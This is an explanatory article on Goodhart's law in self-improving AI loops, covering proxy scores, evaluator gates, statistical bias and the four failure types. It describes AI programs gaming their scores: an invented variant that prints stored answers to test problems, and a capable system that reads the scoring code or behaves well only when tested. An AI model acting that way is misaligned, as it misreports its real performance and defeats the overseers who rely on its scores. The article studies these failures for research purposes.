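# Goodhart's law in self-improving systems: when a loop optimizes its own measure of progress

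## How an improvement loop works and what it measures

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. It came out of British monetary policy in the 1970s, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals and universities. In artificial intelligence, it applies to programs that improve themselves by producing altered versions of themselves, scoring the versions and building on the best. The score is a substitute for something engineers cannot measure directly, such as how well a program writes software in general. Every round of selection favours versions that score well, but a version can score well without being any better. This may eventually stop such systems from improving, or it may only make their progress slower than it looks.

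### One round of the loop

An *improvement loop* is a process that repeatedly produces variants of a system, scores them and builds on the ones it keeps. Take a small invented case: a program of a few hundred lines that passes coding problems to a language model, runs the code that comes back and hands over an answer. Its developers have given it 20 practice problems, each with an automatic test, and it solves 8 of them. They also let it edit its own source file. One round goes like this:

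1. The loop picks a *parent*, the version to modify. At the start there is only one.
2. The parent reads its own source and writes a changed copy, the *variant*. Say the change makes the program try again whenever its first attempt crashes.
3. An *evaluator*, here the script that runs the tests, scores the variant. It solves 11 of the 20.
4. Since 11 beats 8, the variant becomes the *incumbent*, the best-scoring version so far. Had it solved 7, the loop would have thrown it away.
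5. The incumbent serves as the next parent, and its new retry code now helps to write the next variant.

The language model stays the same throughout. Only the *harness* changes, the code around the model that controls its tools, memory and search.

Real loops differ mostly in how they choose which version to modify next. Some build only on the current best version. Others keep an archive and sometimes return to a weaker version because it may lead to a better one. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites its own code, works this way. Because testing takes a lot of resources, Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, fitted a simple formula that ranks eight proposed edits before any of them runs, and tested only the top one.

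Suppose that in the ninth round a variant recognizes four practice problems by their wording and prints stored answers. Its score goes from 11 to 15, and the loop keeps it. This is *metric gaming*, which means raising the score by exploiting how the evaluator computes it. In the step 4 comparison, these four points count the same as the three that came from the retry code.

### The score and the thing it stands for

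The number of practice problems solved is a *proxy*, the measurable score the loop uses for selection. *True performance* is how well the program does what its designers want, which here is to write correct code for whatever problems users bring.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, write J(p) for the true score of a program p, and V(p, q) for the gate that determines whether q may replace p, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The gate must always finish and give an answer, but J need not, because a perfect evaluation might need unlimited testing. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, so that V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The gate in the example is not sound, because it accepted the stored answers, and not complete, because it would reject a variant that served users better but lost one practice problem.

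Researchers can only estimate true performance, and the estimate depends on which data the loop has already used. In machine learning, a system learns directly from *training data*, and scores on a *validation set* decide which variants survive the search. A *held-out set* plays no part in the search, and researchers use it only to check the result. Darzi and colleagues used all three in one experiment. They fitted their ranking formula on 16 tasks. Scores on a second group, 48 tasks from the Python benchmark HumanEval+ or 64 from the multi-language benchmark Polyglot, determined the parents, the archive and the final winner. They then reported the winner's score on the remaining 100 or 145 tasks. With the model GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the winning agents solved an average of 87.0% of the held-out tasks over twelve runs, compared with 81.2% for the starting agent.

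Even without gaming, the winning version's validation score tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose a loop tests 25 versions on 48 tasks, and every version would solve 80% of such tasks in the long run. If their luck varies independently, the best of them will score about 90%, and the extra ten points are noise that comes from selecting the highest score. In ordinary model selection, people fix the list of candidates beforehand, but an agent that rewrites itself can keep adding to it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) concludes that a validation gain is not enough to show real improvement unless the set of versions the agent can reach stays bounded relative to the available data.

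Whether tasks are held out depends on how they are used. If a developer looks at the held-out score and then changes the search, those tasks become validation data.

### Improving an artifact or improving the improver

In the example, the program that solves the problems also writes its own successor, but many loops don't work this way. One is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among those that rely on running code where proofs are unavailable. It searches for better algorithms by scoring candidate programs, but the algorithm it finds does not normally go on to run the search. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a test for telling the two kinds of loop apart: whether a change that the loop keeps alters how the loop makes its next change.

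The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) passes this test in about the simplest way possible. Its improver optimizes other programs against a utility function and then receives its own code to optimize. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models, according to the summary in *Dalek* (2026). The recursive step therefore doesn't guarantee improvement by itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a more thorough design, in which a single editable program contains both a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that writes the modifications. The procedure for making changes can therefore be changed too.

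In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this distinction.

A faulty score plausibly does more damage when the loop improves the system that makes the improvements. If an algorithm search gives a high score to an algorithm that only appears to work, the developers get one bad algorithm and can discard it. In the invented example, however, the version with the stored answers writes version ten and passes on both the stored answers and the code that recognizes test problems.

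### Why these systems test their changes

A system that could prove each change beneficial would not need test scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out such a design on paper. A Gödel machine begins with two pieces of software, one that acts in its environment by any ordinary method and one that searches for proofs. Its initial code also contains axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the code itself and a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of one particular theorem:

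u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Once the machine has the proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes every rewrite the machine might find later, so a switch that passes is better than waiting for another, and the machine cannot get stuck by taking a small gain too early.

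Schmidhuber accepted that this requirement makes the machine ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* he noted that practical implementations did not yet exist. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only changes certified by a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. In their simplest case, a program's true score is 1 if it stops on a given input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To certify an improvement, someone must show that the old program scored 0. This can mean showing that it never stops, and no mechanical procedure can do that for every program that never stops.

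Dropping the proofs doesn't make perfect judgment possible either. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for all programs. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. If each test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, the gate can avoid this problem by testing every proposal. But the guarantee then covers only the time-limited score, which is a proxy.

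An extra testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the task and the model inside the agent, and there is no obvious set of axioms from which to derive the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore call proof "impossible in practice" for most changes and use benchmark results instead. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a position in between. Its system accepts a change only when the evidence for it, on a specified objective, keeps the risk of error within a limit budgeted over the whole run.

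A Gödel machine still relies on a proxy, because it proves only that a rewrite raises u, the utility function someone wrote for it. If u captures only part of what the designers want, the proof covers only that part.

### A law from monetary policy

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new system of monetary management. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the British economist Charles Goodhart examined the trouble that followed, and he later described the background in a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they targeted a measure of the money supply. Each country picked the measure that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained part of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown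 looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about audits of British universities and draws on the work of the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since split the law into four variants.

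The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at much the same idea by studying social programs. Campbell's law, from a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), states that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases closely resembles the program with the stored answers. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for pay that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that they had taught the answers to items on the final test. The contractors argued in their defence that the agreed goal *was* a higher score on that test.

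Contractors and banks react to incentives, and much of the social-science literature is about how people respond to targets. An improvement loop can produce the same result without any such reaction. The variant with the stored answers may have come from a random edit, and selecting variants by score is enough to keep it.

### Tax, cap and reversal

If we plot the proxy and true performance over the rounds of a run, with both curves starting at the same height, the proxy curve rises because the loop builds on variants that raise it. *Proxy drift* is the gap that widens between the curves as the loop keeps selecting on the proxy. It can take three forms, which have very different implications for self-improvement.

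Drift acts as a *tax* when true performance keeps rising, but each step adds less to it than the score suggests. If the score climbs from 40% to 70% while true performance climbs from 40% to 55%, the tax is half of the apparent gain. The loop still works, and its owners can make more real progress by running it longer.

Under a *cap*, drift stops true performance from rising further, however long the loop runs on that proxy. True performance rises with the proxy at first, then levels off while the proxy keeps rising. The proxy's continued rise is essential to diagnosing a cap, because if both level off, the loop may have run out of changes it can find, and a better test would not obviously help.

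A *reversal* is drift under which true performance falls while the proxy rises. Typically the true curve would reach a peak and then turn down, so that the final version is worse than one the loop has already left behind. Moser and colleagues construct a bare example, in which true performance falls from the first step. A benchmark has 2k tasks and a time limit. The first program solves every task correctly but too slowly to earn any credit. Each update makes one more task fast and breaks another. With six tasks (k = 3), the run looks like this:

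| Version | Solved within the time limit (proxy) | Solved with unlimited time (true performance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that measures the timed score without error accepts all three updates. No variant games the score or needs a model of the gate. The two columns start apart and end equal, so the harm shows only in the direction each column moves. Rerunning the old tasks with a longer time limit would reveal the harm immediately, but testing on new tasks with the same limit would not.

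These shapes can be hard to tell apart in a real run. A tax that grows heavier each round looks like a cap for a while, and a flat stretch may be the top of a reversal. No finite experiment can confirm a cap, because the definition includes the words "however long". An experiment can show that true performance stood still for 50 rounds while the score rose, but showing that performance would never have moved again requires an argument about the proxy itself.

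## Four ways selection breaks the link between score and goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with a regulator who wants to raise a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so permits only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. An improvement loop fits this description closely. Its gate is the regulator, its variants are the states, M is the proxy and G is true performance. The link between M and G can fail in four ways. In *regressional* failure, high scores partly reflect luck. In *extremal* failure, selection can move the system into a region where M no longer tracks G. In *causal* failure, someone can raise M by a route that bypasses G. In *adversarial* failure, an agent with a different goal can influence M for its own ends.

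Most of their examples concern a single choice from a fixed set of options. A loop chooses repeatedly and generates each new set of options from the last winner, so luck and exploits can carry over from one round to the next.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

In the simplest model the score is quality plus error:

M = G + E

Suppose a loop tests 100 variants whose qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winner's score is error, and its expected quality is only about 1.8. A test without error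 would select a variant with an average quality of about 2.5. Scoring every variant four times and averaging the results would raise the winner's expected quality to about 2.2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. If quality (G) and error (E) are normally distributed with mean zero, a variant's expected quality is its score times Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)). True performance therefore keeps rising with the score as long as nothing else is wrong. But heavy-tailed error can change that, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves.

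Some readers doubt that this belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of an earlier version of the scheme, points out that becoming a target hasn't made the measure any worse. In the example, an extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality both at the top of the range and in the middle. That seems right, and it is why regressional error by itself usually just reduces the gain in quality by a fixed proportion, here 50%.

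Now let each winner become the parent of 100 new variants. Each variant's quality is the parent's plus a normal change with standard deviation 1, and the loop scores everything afresh each round, including the parent. On average the run goes like this:

| Round | Winner's quality | Winner's score when picked | Sum of measured gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
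| 3 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 35.5 |

The latest score is always about 1.8 too high. This gap doesn't widen, because each retest removes the previous winner's luck. But the sum of the gains includes the luck from every round.

This happened when Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran eight cycles of prompt changes on Ash, a mental-health chatbot with real users. In each cycle, software agents analysed recent conversations and proposed new prompts. The company tested up to three of them against the current prompt for about 48 hours, and the best one replaced the current prompt if it performed better. The proxy was next-day retention, the rate at which users came back the following day. Chaining the measured gains gives a 29.4% improvement. After a Bayesian correction, which shrinks each winner's gain toward the average of the tested prompts, the estimate is 13.2%.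 More than half of the apparent progress was probably luck, but the rest looks real, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was distinguishable from statistical noise from the fifth cycle on.

The table is optimistic in that its average edit does no harm. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, with four rewrites per generation. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they would have replaced.

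If the pool contains no improvements, selecting for luck lowers quality. Suppose every edit reduces quality by exactly half a point and the measurement error still has a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 variants will appear to beat a freshly scored parent by about 2.0 points, so the loop accepts a loss in nearly every round. Hu and Tang prove more generally that when all proposals are equally harmful and each round uses a fresh test, a loop that accepts any apparent gain steadily loses quality, even though every change it accepts looks like an improvement. Ordinary noise can therefore produce a reversal without any gaming.

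### When the incumbent keeps its lucky score

Retesting costs money, and many loops simply store the incumbent's score. After the first round of the example, the typical incumbent has a quality of 1.8 and a score of 3.5. If the loop next tests a single new variant, its chance of acceptance depends heavily on whether the incumbent has to sit the test again:

| True quality of the new variant | Accepted if the loop retests the incumbent | Accepted if the incumbent keeps its 3.5 |
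| --- | --- | --- |
| One point better | 76% | 22% |
| Equal | 50% | 4% |
| One point worse | 24% | 0.3% |

Comparing new variants with the stored score rejects nearly four in five of those that are really a full point better. Luck adds about 1.3 points on average to the scores of those that pass, so the next incumbent's score is inflated too. This would hardly matter if every round tested 100 variants with the original spread, because the top score would average 5.3 and easily beat the stored one. It matters when a loop tests only a few variants at a time or when its edits have small effects, which is probably common once the easy gains have been made.

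A stored lucky score also has a benefit, shown in the bottom row of the table. It keeps out almost all harmful variants, while a retest lets in about a quarter of them. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm of blocking good variants depends on how many good variants there are.

A lucky incumbent also blocks its variants less if they inherit its luck. When a loop reuses the same test items, an instruction that happens to suit those items may produce rewrites that suit them too. Both then get the same unearned points, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the score inflated.

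Hu and Tang looked for the effect, which they call *lock-in*, in loops that reused their test items. With 16 items, the incumbent's score overstated its held-out accuracy by 7.6 points in the first three generations and by 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20. With 256 items, the figures were 0.0 and 1.7. Changes that the 16-item loops accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while a model with fresh tests gave 9.7. This is as expected if part of a newcomer's luck only offsets the incumbent's. It's less clear that lock-in harmed these loops. In runs with 256 test items, 14% of late candidates had held-out gains below 1.8 points, and the loops accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so these gains may not have been real. In one setting, Hu and Tang also drew new test items every generation,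 and the final result was no better, though they had only three runs.

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who search for solutions by random mutation and selection, face the same choice. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, retest the parent in every round because an overrated parent makes all its offspring look worse, which can leave the search stuck for a long time. Two of them then found a case where retesting does far more harm than keeping the old score. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied a standard benchmark that scores a string of n bits by the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips a bit before scoring. A simple algorithm that retests its parent solves the problem in reasonable time only if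 noise affects no more than about log(n)/n² of the evaluations, which for 100 bits is very roughly one in 2,000. The same algorithm with stored scores still solves it in reasonable time when noise affects a fixed share of evaluations, whatever the length of the string.

Each retest of a good parent may give it a low score by chance and let a worse solution replace it. If the score is stored instead, an inflated one blocks replacement only until a mutation produces a solution that is actually that good, which doesn't take long on this benchmark. Antipov and Doerr expect similar results elsewhere, provided that mutations vary more than the noise does. Language-model loops with very small tests often don't meet this condition. In the settings that Hu and Tang examined with 16 test items, the winning rewrite's held-out advantage over the other candidates was between 1 and 51% of its measured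 advantage.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the score worked

A proxy usually earns its place because it tracked the goal among the systems people had already seen. Suppose developers notice that coding programs which run more checks before answering write better code, and they decide to score variants by the number of checks, c. The true benefit is

G = c − c²/40

but all the existing programs run between zero and four checks, where G is very nearly c. At four checks the score is 4 and the benefit 3.6, a difference nobody would notice. The benefit peaks at 20 checks, and at 40 it is back to zero because the program has become uselessly slow. The score by then is 40.

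Manheim and Garrabrant use *model insufficiency* for cases where the metric is a simplification that works in the observed range, but the terms it neglects grow outside that range. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. The goal G equals M + x while the metric M is at most a, and M + y above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In a self-improving agent, the boundary might be the amount of text its language model can take in at once. Longer notes to itself help the agent until they no longer fit, but the notes would never get that long in a test made of short tasks.

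Repetition matters more here than in the regressional case. A single choice among the existing programs can't select one with 40 checks, because none has that many. A loop that starts with no checks and adds two per round reaches 40 in 20 rounds, and each step looks like the one before. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find this variant especially worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of it. Of the three kinds of drift, the invented loop shows a small tax at first and reversal after round ten.

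### Causal: moving the score without moving the goal

Consider a loop that improves a chatbot, with a *reward model* as its evaluator, a network that has learned from human choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In the data it learned from, people who knew more wrote more, so long answers tended to be good ones. Gao and colleagues use this example, and its causal structure looks like this:

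quality ← informativeness → length → score

A variant instructed to include more facts improves both ends of the diagram, while one instructed to write 800 words improves only the right-hand end, and the evaluator can't tell the two apart. This is *causal Goodhart*, in which changing something that used to accompany the goal fails to improve the goal itself. Manheim and Garrabrant add a less obvious case, in which the intervention works. A teacher who improves everyone's general test-taking skill raises scores on two related tests, but the scores then predict each other less well because the skill that linked them varies less. Likewise, once every variant is highly informative, the loop can learn very little from the remaining differences in length.

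Choosing between existing answers of different lengths would do less harm, since the longer ones really would contain more information. But a loop also intervenes by making edits, and any edit that directly lengthens answers breaks the link between length and information.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a loop in which this can compound. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them itself out of five. It then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-graded answers, and the new version repeated the process. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how such a loop makes answers longer each round. Human preference labels already favour wordy answers, and the long answers that win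 one round become training examples for the next.

The judge can drift as well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that also trains its own judge. After two iterations, the judge's average grade had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7. A loop that used this average to measure progress would count grade inflation as improvement.

Retention on Ash raises a similar doubt. Zhu and colleagues consider it an adequate proxy partly because users who engaged more with the chatbot also improved more on a depression questionnaire. Engagement may help people recover, or recovery may make it easier to keep using an app. In the second case, a prompt that brings users back more often might not help them. The correction from 29.4% to 13.2% adjusts for luck in the retention figures but doesn't show whether engagement helps people recover.

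The categories can overlap, and Gao and colleagues also use length as an example of extremal Goodhart. Perhaps longer answers are better up to a point, and the reward model wrongly extends the pattern beyond it. Padding some short answers to a normal length without adding information could separate the two explanations. The problem is causal if the score rises while quality stays flat, and extremal if padding improves quality within the normal range but not outside it. A real reward model may well have both problems.

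### Adversarial: a system that can model its evaluator

In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial model, the regulator's metric is the goal plus another quantity, X, and an agent who knows this ties its own aim to X. Over all possible states, the agent's aim is unconnected to the quantity it selects on. But the regulator keeps only high-scoring states, where X tends to be high, so those states also tend to serve the agent's aim.

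An adversary can arise inside the loop. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of programs is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, and a search that rewards high scores will tend to find them.

Unlike with luck, the error here does not fall on variants at random. Suppose one of the 100 variants exploits how its evaluator computes the score to add ten points to its own. It wins practically every time, but its expected quality is 0, the same as that of a variant picked at random. Without the manipulation, selection would have given an expected quality of 1.8. Halving the score, the right correction for normal noise, would still give a quality estimate of 5.

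The damage depends on whether later edits can make the trick earn more points. If all its descendants inherit the same ten points, selection among them depends on quality again, and the loop has lost only about one round. If edits can turn ten points into twelve, a variant can raise its score by improving the trick instead of the program, which may well be easier. The problem is worse when the score has a maximum. In the invented loop with 20 practice problems, the four stored answers give full marks on four problems, so those problems can no longer distinguish a good variant from a bad one.

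A program that models its evaluator can also find exploits without relying on lucky edits. Without such a model, a program can find an exploit only by chance, and only testing reveals that the exploit raises the score. A capable program can read the scoring code or guess at it, and work out an exploit before submitting anything. It may also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case a held-out set gives the same false reassurance as the validation set. The self-testing candidate in Moser and colleagues' impossibility proof is the limiting case.

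Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. Coding agents that rewrite themselves have since gamed their scores.

The border between adversarial and causal Goodhart is blurred. If a random edit produces the stored answers, the failure is causal, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*. If a variant reads the test file and stores the answers to win, the failure is adversarial, though the resulting code could be identical. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad, and that its definition refers to agents while the others are statistical. In a reply, Manheim agreed that this category was the least clear of the four, and argued that multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures set off by misaligned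 goals or poor coordination. Mateusz proposes a different division in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. The distinction matters to someone running a loop mainly because it affects the remedy. Deleting the stored answers is enough after an accident, but a variant that worked them out once can do it again.

### What Bayesian correction and fresh data can repair

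A Bayesian correction combines the score with a *prior*, a prediction made before testing of how good variants are. "Fresh data" can mean new test items that the loop scores the same way, or new evidence that its developers collect about the goal itself, for example by asking people to judge the latest variants.

| Variant | Bayesian correction | New items, same scoring | New evidence about the goal |
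| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Removes the average overstatement if the prior is right | Gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen variant | Does the same, usually at higher cost |
| Extremal | Works only if the prior anticipates the failure | Helps only if the failure shows up in the score | Helps if it comes from the current variants |
| Causal | Works only with the right causal model | Fails, because length still earns points | Helps if the judges don't share the bias |
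| Adversarial | Fails unless the prior covers the exploit | Catches exploits tied to the old items | Helps until the system can model the new judges |

Even in the regressional case, correcting the scores changes the winner only when some scores are more reliable than others. In the example, the errors are equal, so the correction halves every score and the same variant wins. Suppose instead that variant A scores 3.0 on a small test with an error variance of 4, and variant B scores 2.0 on a large test with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so the loop should take B. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that, in randomized experiments, the best correction depends on whether the goal is to pick the best option or to estimate its value.

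Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after selection. Hu and Tang built an acceptance rule with a prior from pilot runs and compared it with accepting any apparent gain. With 16 test items, their rule finished 2.1 points lower on average (standard error 1.1). The same kind of correction had improved isolated decisions on fresh tests, so the problem seems to be reusing the items over a whole run. A plain audit was better at measuring progress. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 untouched items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

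New evidence about the goal helps more with the other variants. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh human judgments k times during a run. Under their simplifying assumptions, the regressional loss stays unchanged, while the remaining loss shrinks by an amount proportional to log k. They group the causal error involving length with the regressional loss, so new labels with the same bias wouldn't fix it. Developers would have to change the scoring instead. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* adds a length penalty, which changed the average length difference between winning and losing answers from 1,031 characters to −21. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead trains the reward model to ignore the spurious correlation. Both fixes require someone to have already noticed that length was a problem.

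Extremal failures are harder to correct in advance. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats both extremal and regressional failures as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant are less confident. A good enough prior would solve the problem in principle, but they doubt that anyone can trust a prior to judge proposals that a search has optimized to look good to it. They discuss *quantilization* as an alternative, which means picking at random from, say, the top 1% of a set of options with a known low average error, rather than taking the very best. If the average error in the set is at most c and the chosen fraction is f, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, so choosing from the top 1% can multiply the average error by up to 100. The method needs a trusted set to begin with, and in a self-improving system, an agent that selects this way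 has no special reason to keep doing so when it rewrites its own selection code.

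## When further selection stops helping or does harm

Quantilization deliberately limits how strongly it selects. Whether that is wise depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how often the score is wrong by a large amount.

Suppose a variant's score is its quality plus an error, and one variant scores 10. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5. The likelihood of a value x is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so two fives have a likelihood proportional to exp(−25), while an average variant with an error of 10 has one proportional to exp(−50). If the error instead follows a power law, so that an error ten times as large is only, say, a thousand times rarer, the most likely explanation is a fairly ordinary variant with an error of about 10. Harder selection then mostly finds larger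 errors, whereas with normally distributed errors it finds better variants.

### The weak law and the strong law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turned this into theorems. Their measure is again quality plus error, M = G + ξ, and for most of their results they assume that G and ξ are independent. They study how M and G correlate among the top fraction f of candidates ranked by M. Under what they call the *weak* Goodhart's law, the correlation goes to zero as f shrinks, so choosing more strictly is useless. Under the *strong* law, the correlation turns negative, so choosing more strictly does harm.

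| True quality | Error | As f shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls to zero very slowly, average quality keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Average quality rises, then stays level (weak) |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Average quality rises, then falls back to its unselected level (strong) |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail | Correlation goes to 1 |
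| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail | Correlation turns negative (strong) |

The theorem behind the last two rows is the central one because it shows that the outcome depends on how thick the error's tail is compared with quality's tail. Large errors do little damage if large differences in quality are even more common.

When errors follow a power law, the better candidates among those that pass the bar tend to have lower scores. Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, the bar is 10, and an error known to exceed x averages 1.5x. Candidates of quality 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, so those that pass have an average score of 15. Candidates of quality 1 need an error of only 9, so the errors of those that pass average 13.5 and their scores average 14.5.

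When quality is bounded and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that further selection can become counterproductive once the fraction kept, f, falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before any selection. With ρ = 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

As long as the error is independent of quality, selection can't make the average result worse than picking at random, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to score above the cutoff. Under the strong law, tighter selection then loses the gains that moderate selection had made. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse candidates have thicker-tailed errors. Average quality then falls without limit as selection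 tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality.

### What changes without independence

Error and quality are unlikely to be independent in a self-improving program. A program that prints stored answers gains unearned points and often gets worse at the real task, since the stored answers replace working code. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in two cases. They also redefined the laws in terms of average quality, which stays below some level short of its maximum under the weak law and goes to its minimum under the strong law. They call a situation *benign* when the correlation among top candidates fades to zero but quality still goes to its maximum.

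Selection works in the example where quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 within the top 1%, where the scores are too close together to be a good guide to which candidate is better. Even so, the average quality of that top 1% is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for all candidates.

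In their first case, quality and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. Among candidates above a high bar m, average quality is approximately

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ))

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error does, which makes the fraction always positive. They conclude that dependence between the two doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Without that assumption, dependence can reverse the effect even with light tails. For example, if quality and error are jointly normal with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point on average.

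In the second case, a constructed example, quality is never negative and worse candidates tend to have larger, power-law errors. Average quality goes to zero, the worst possible value. It gets there faster when the error's tail is thinner, because then only the very worst candidates can produce an error big enough to pass. Tail thickness alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

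### A rare bug worth ten points

Suppose again that quality and measurement error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate in 1,000 has a bug that adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality.

| Candidates tested | Chance of meeting the bug | Winner's expected quality without the bug | Winner's expected quality with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
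| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2,500 | 92% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 3.1 | 1.8 |

In a search of 100 candidates, there is a 90.5% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none has the bug, and the winner's expected quality is then 1.77. Otherwise, a candidate with the bug almost always wins. It is usually the only one in the pool, so its expected quality is 0. Averaged over both cases, the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. In a search of 10,000, about ten candidates have the bug, and they outscore all the others. The winner is in effect the best of those ten, and testing the other 9,990 does not improve its quality.

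More careful measurement doesn't fix this, because the bug adds the same ten points every time. Scoring every candidate four times and averaging would raise the expected quality from a search of 10,000 only to about 1.3, compared with 3.4 if there were no bug.

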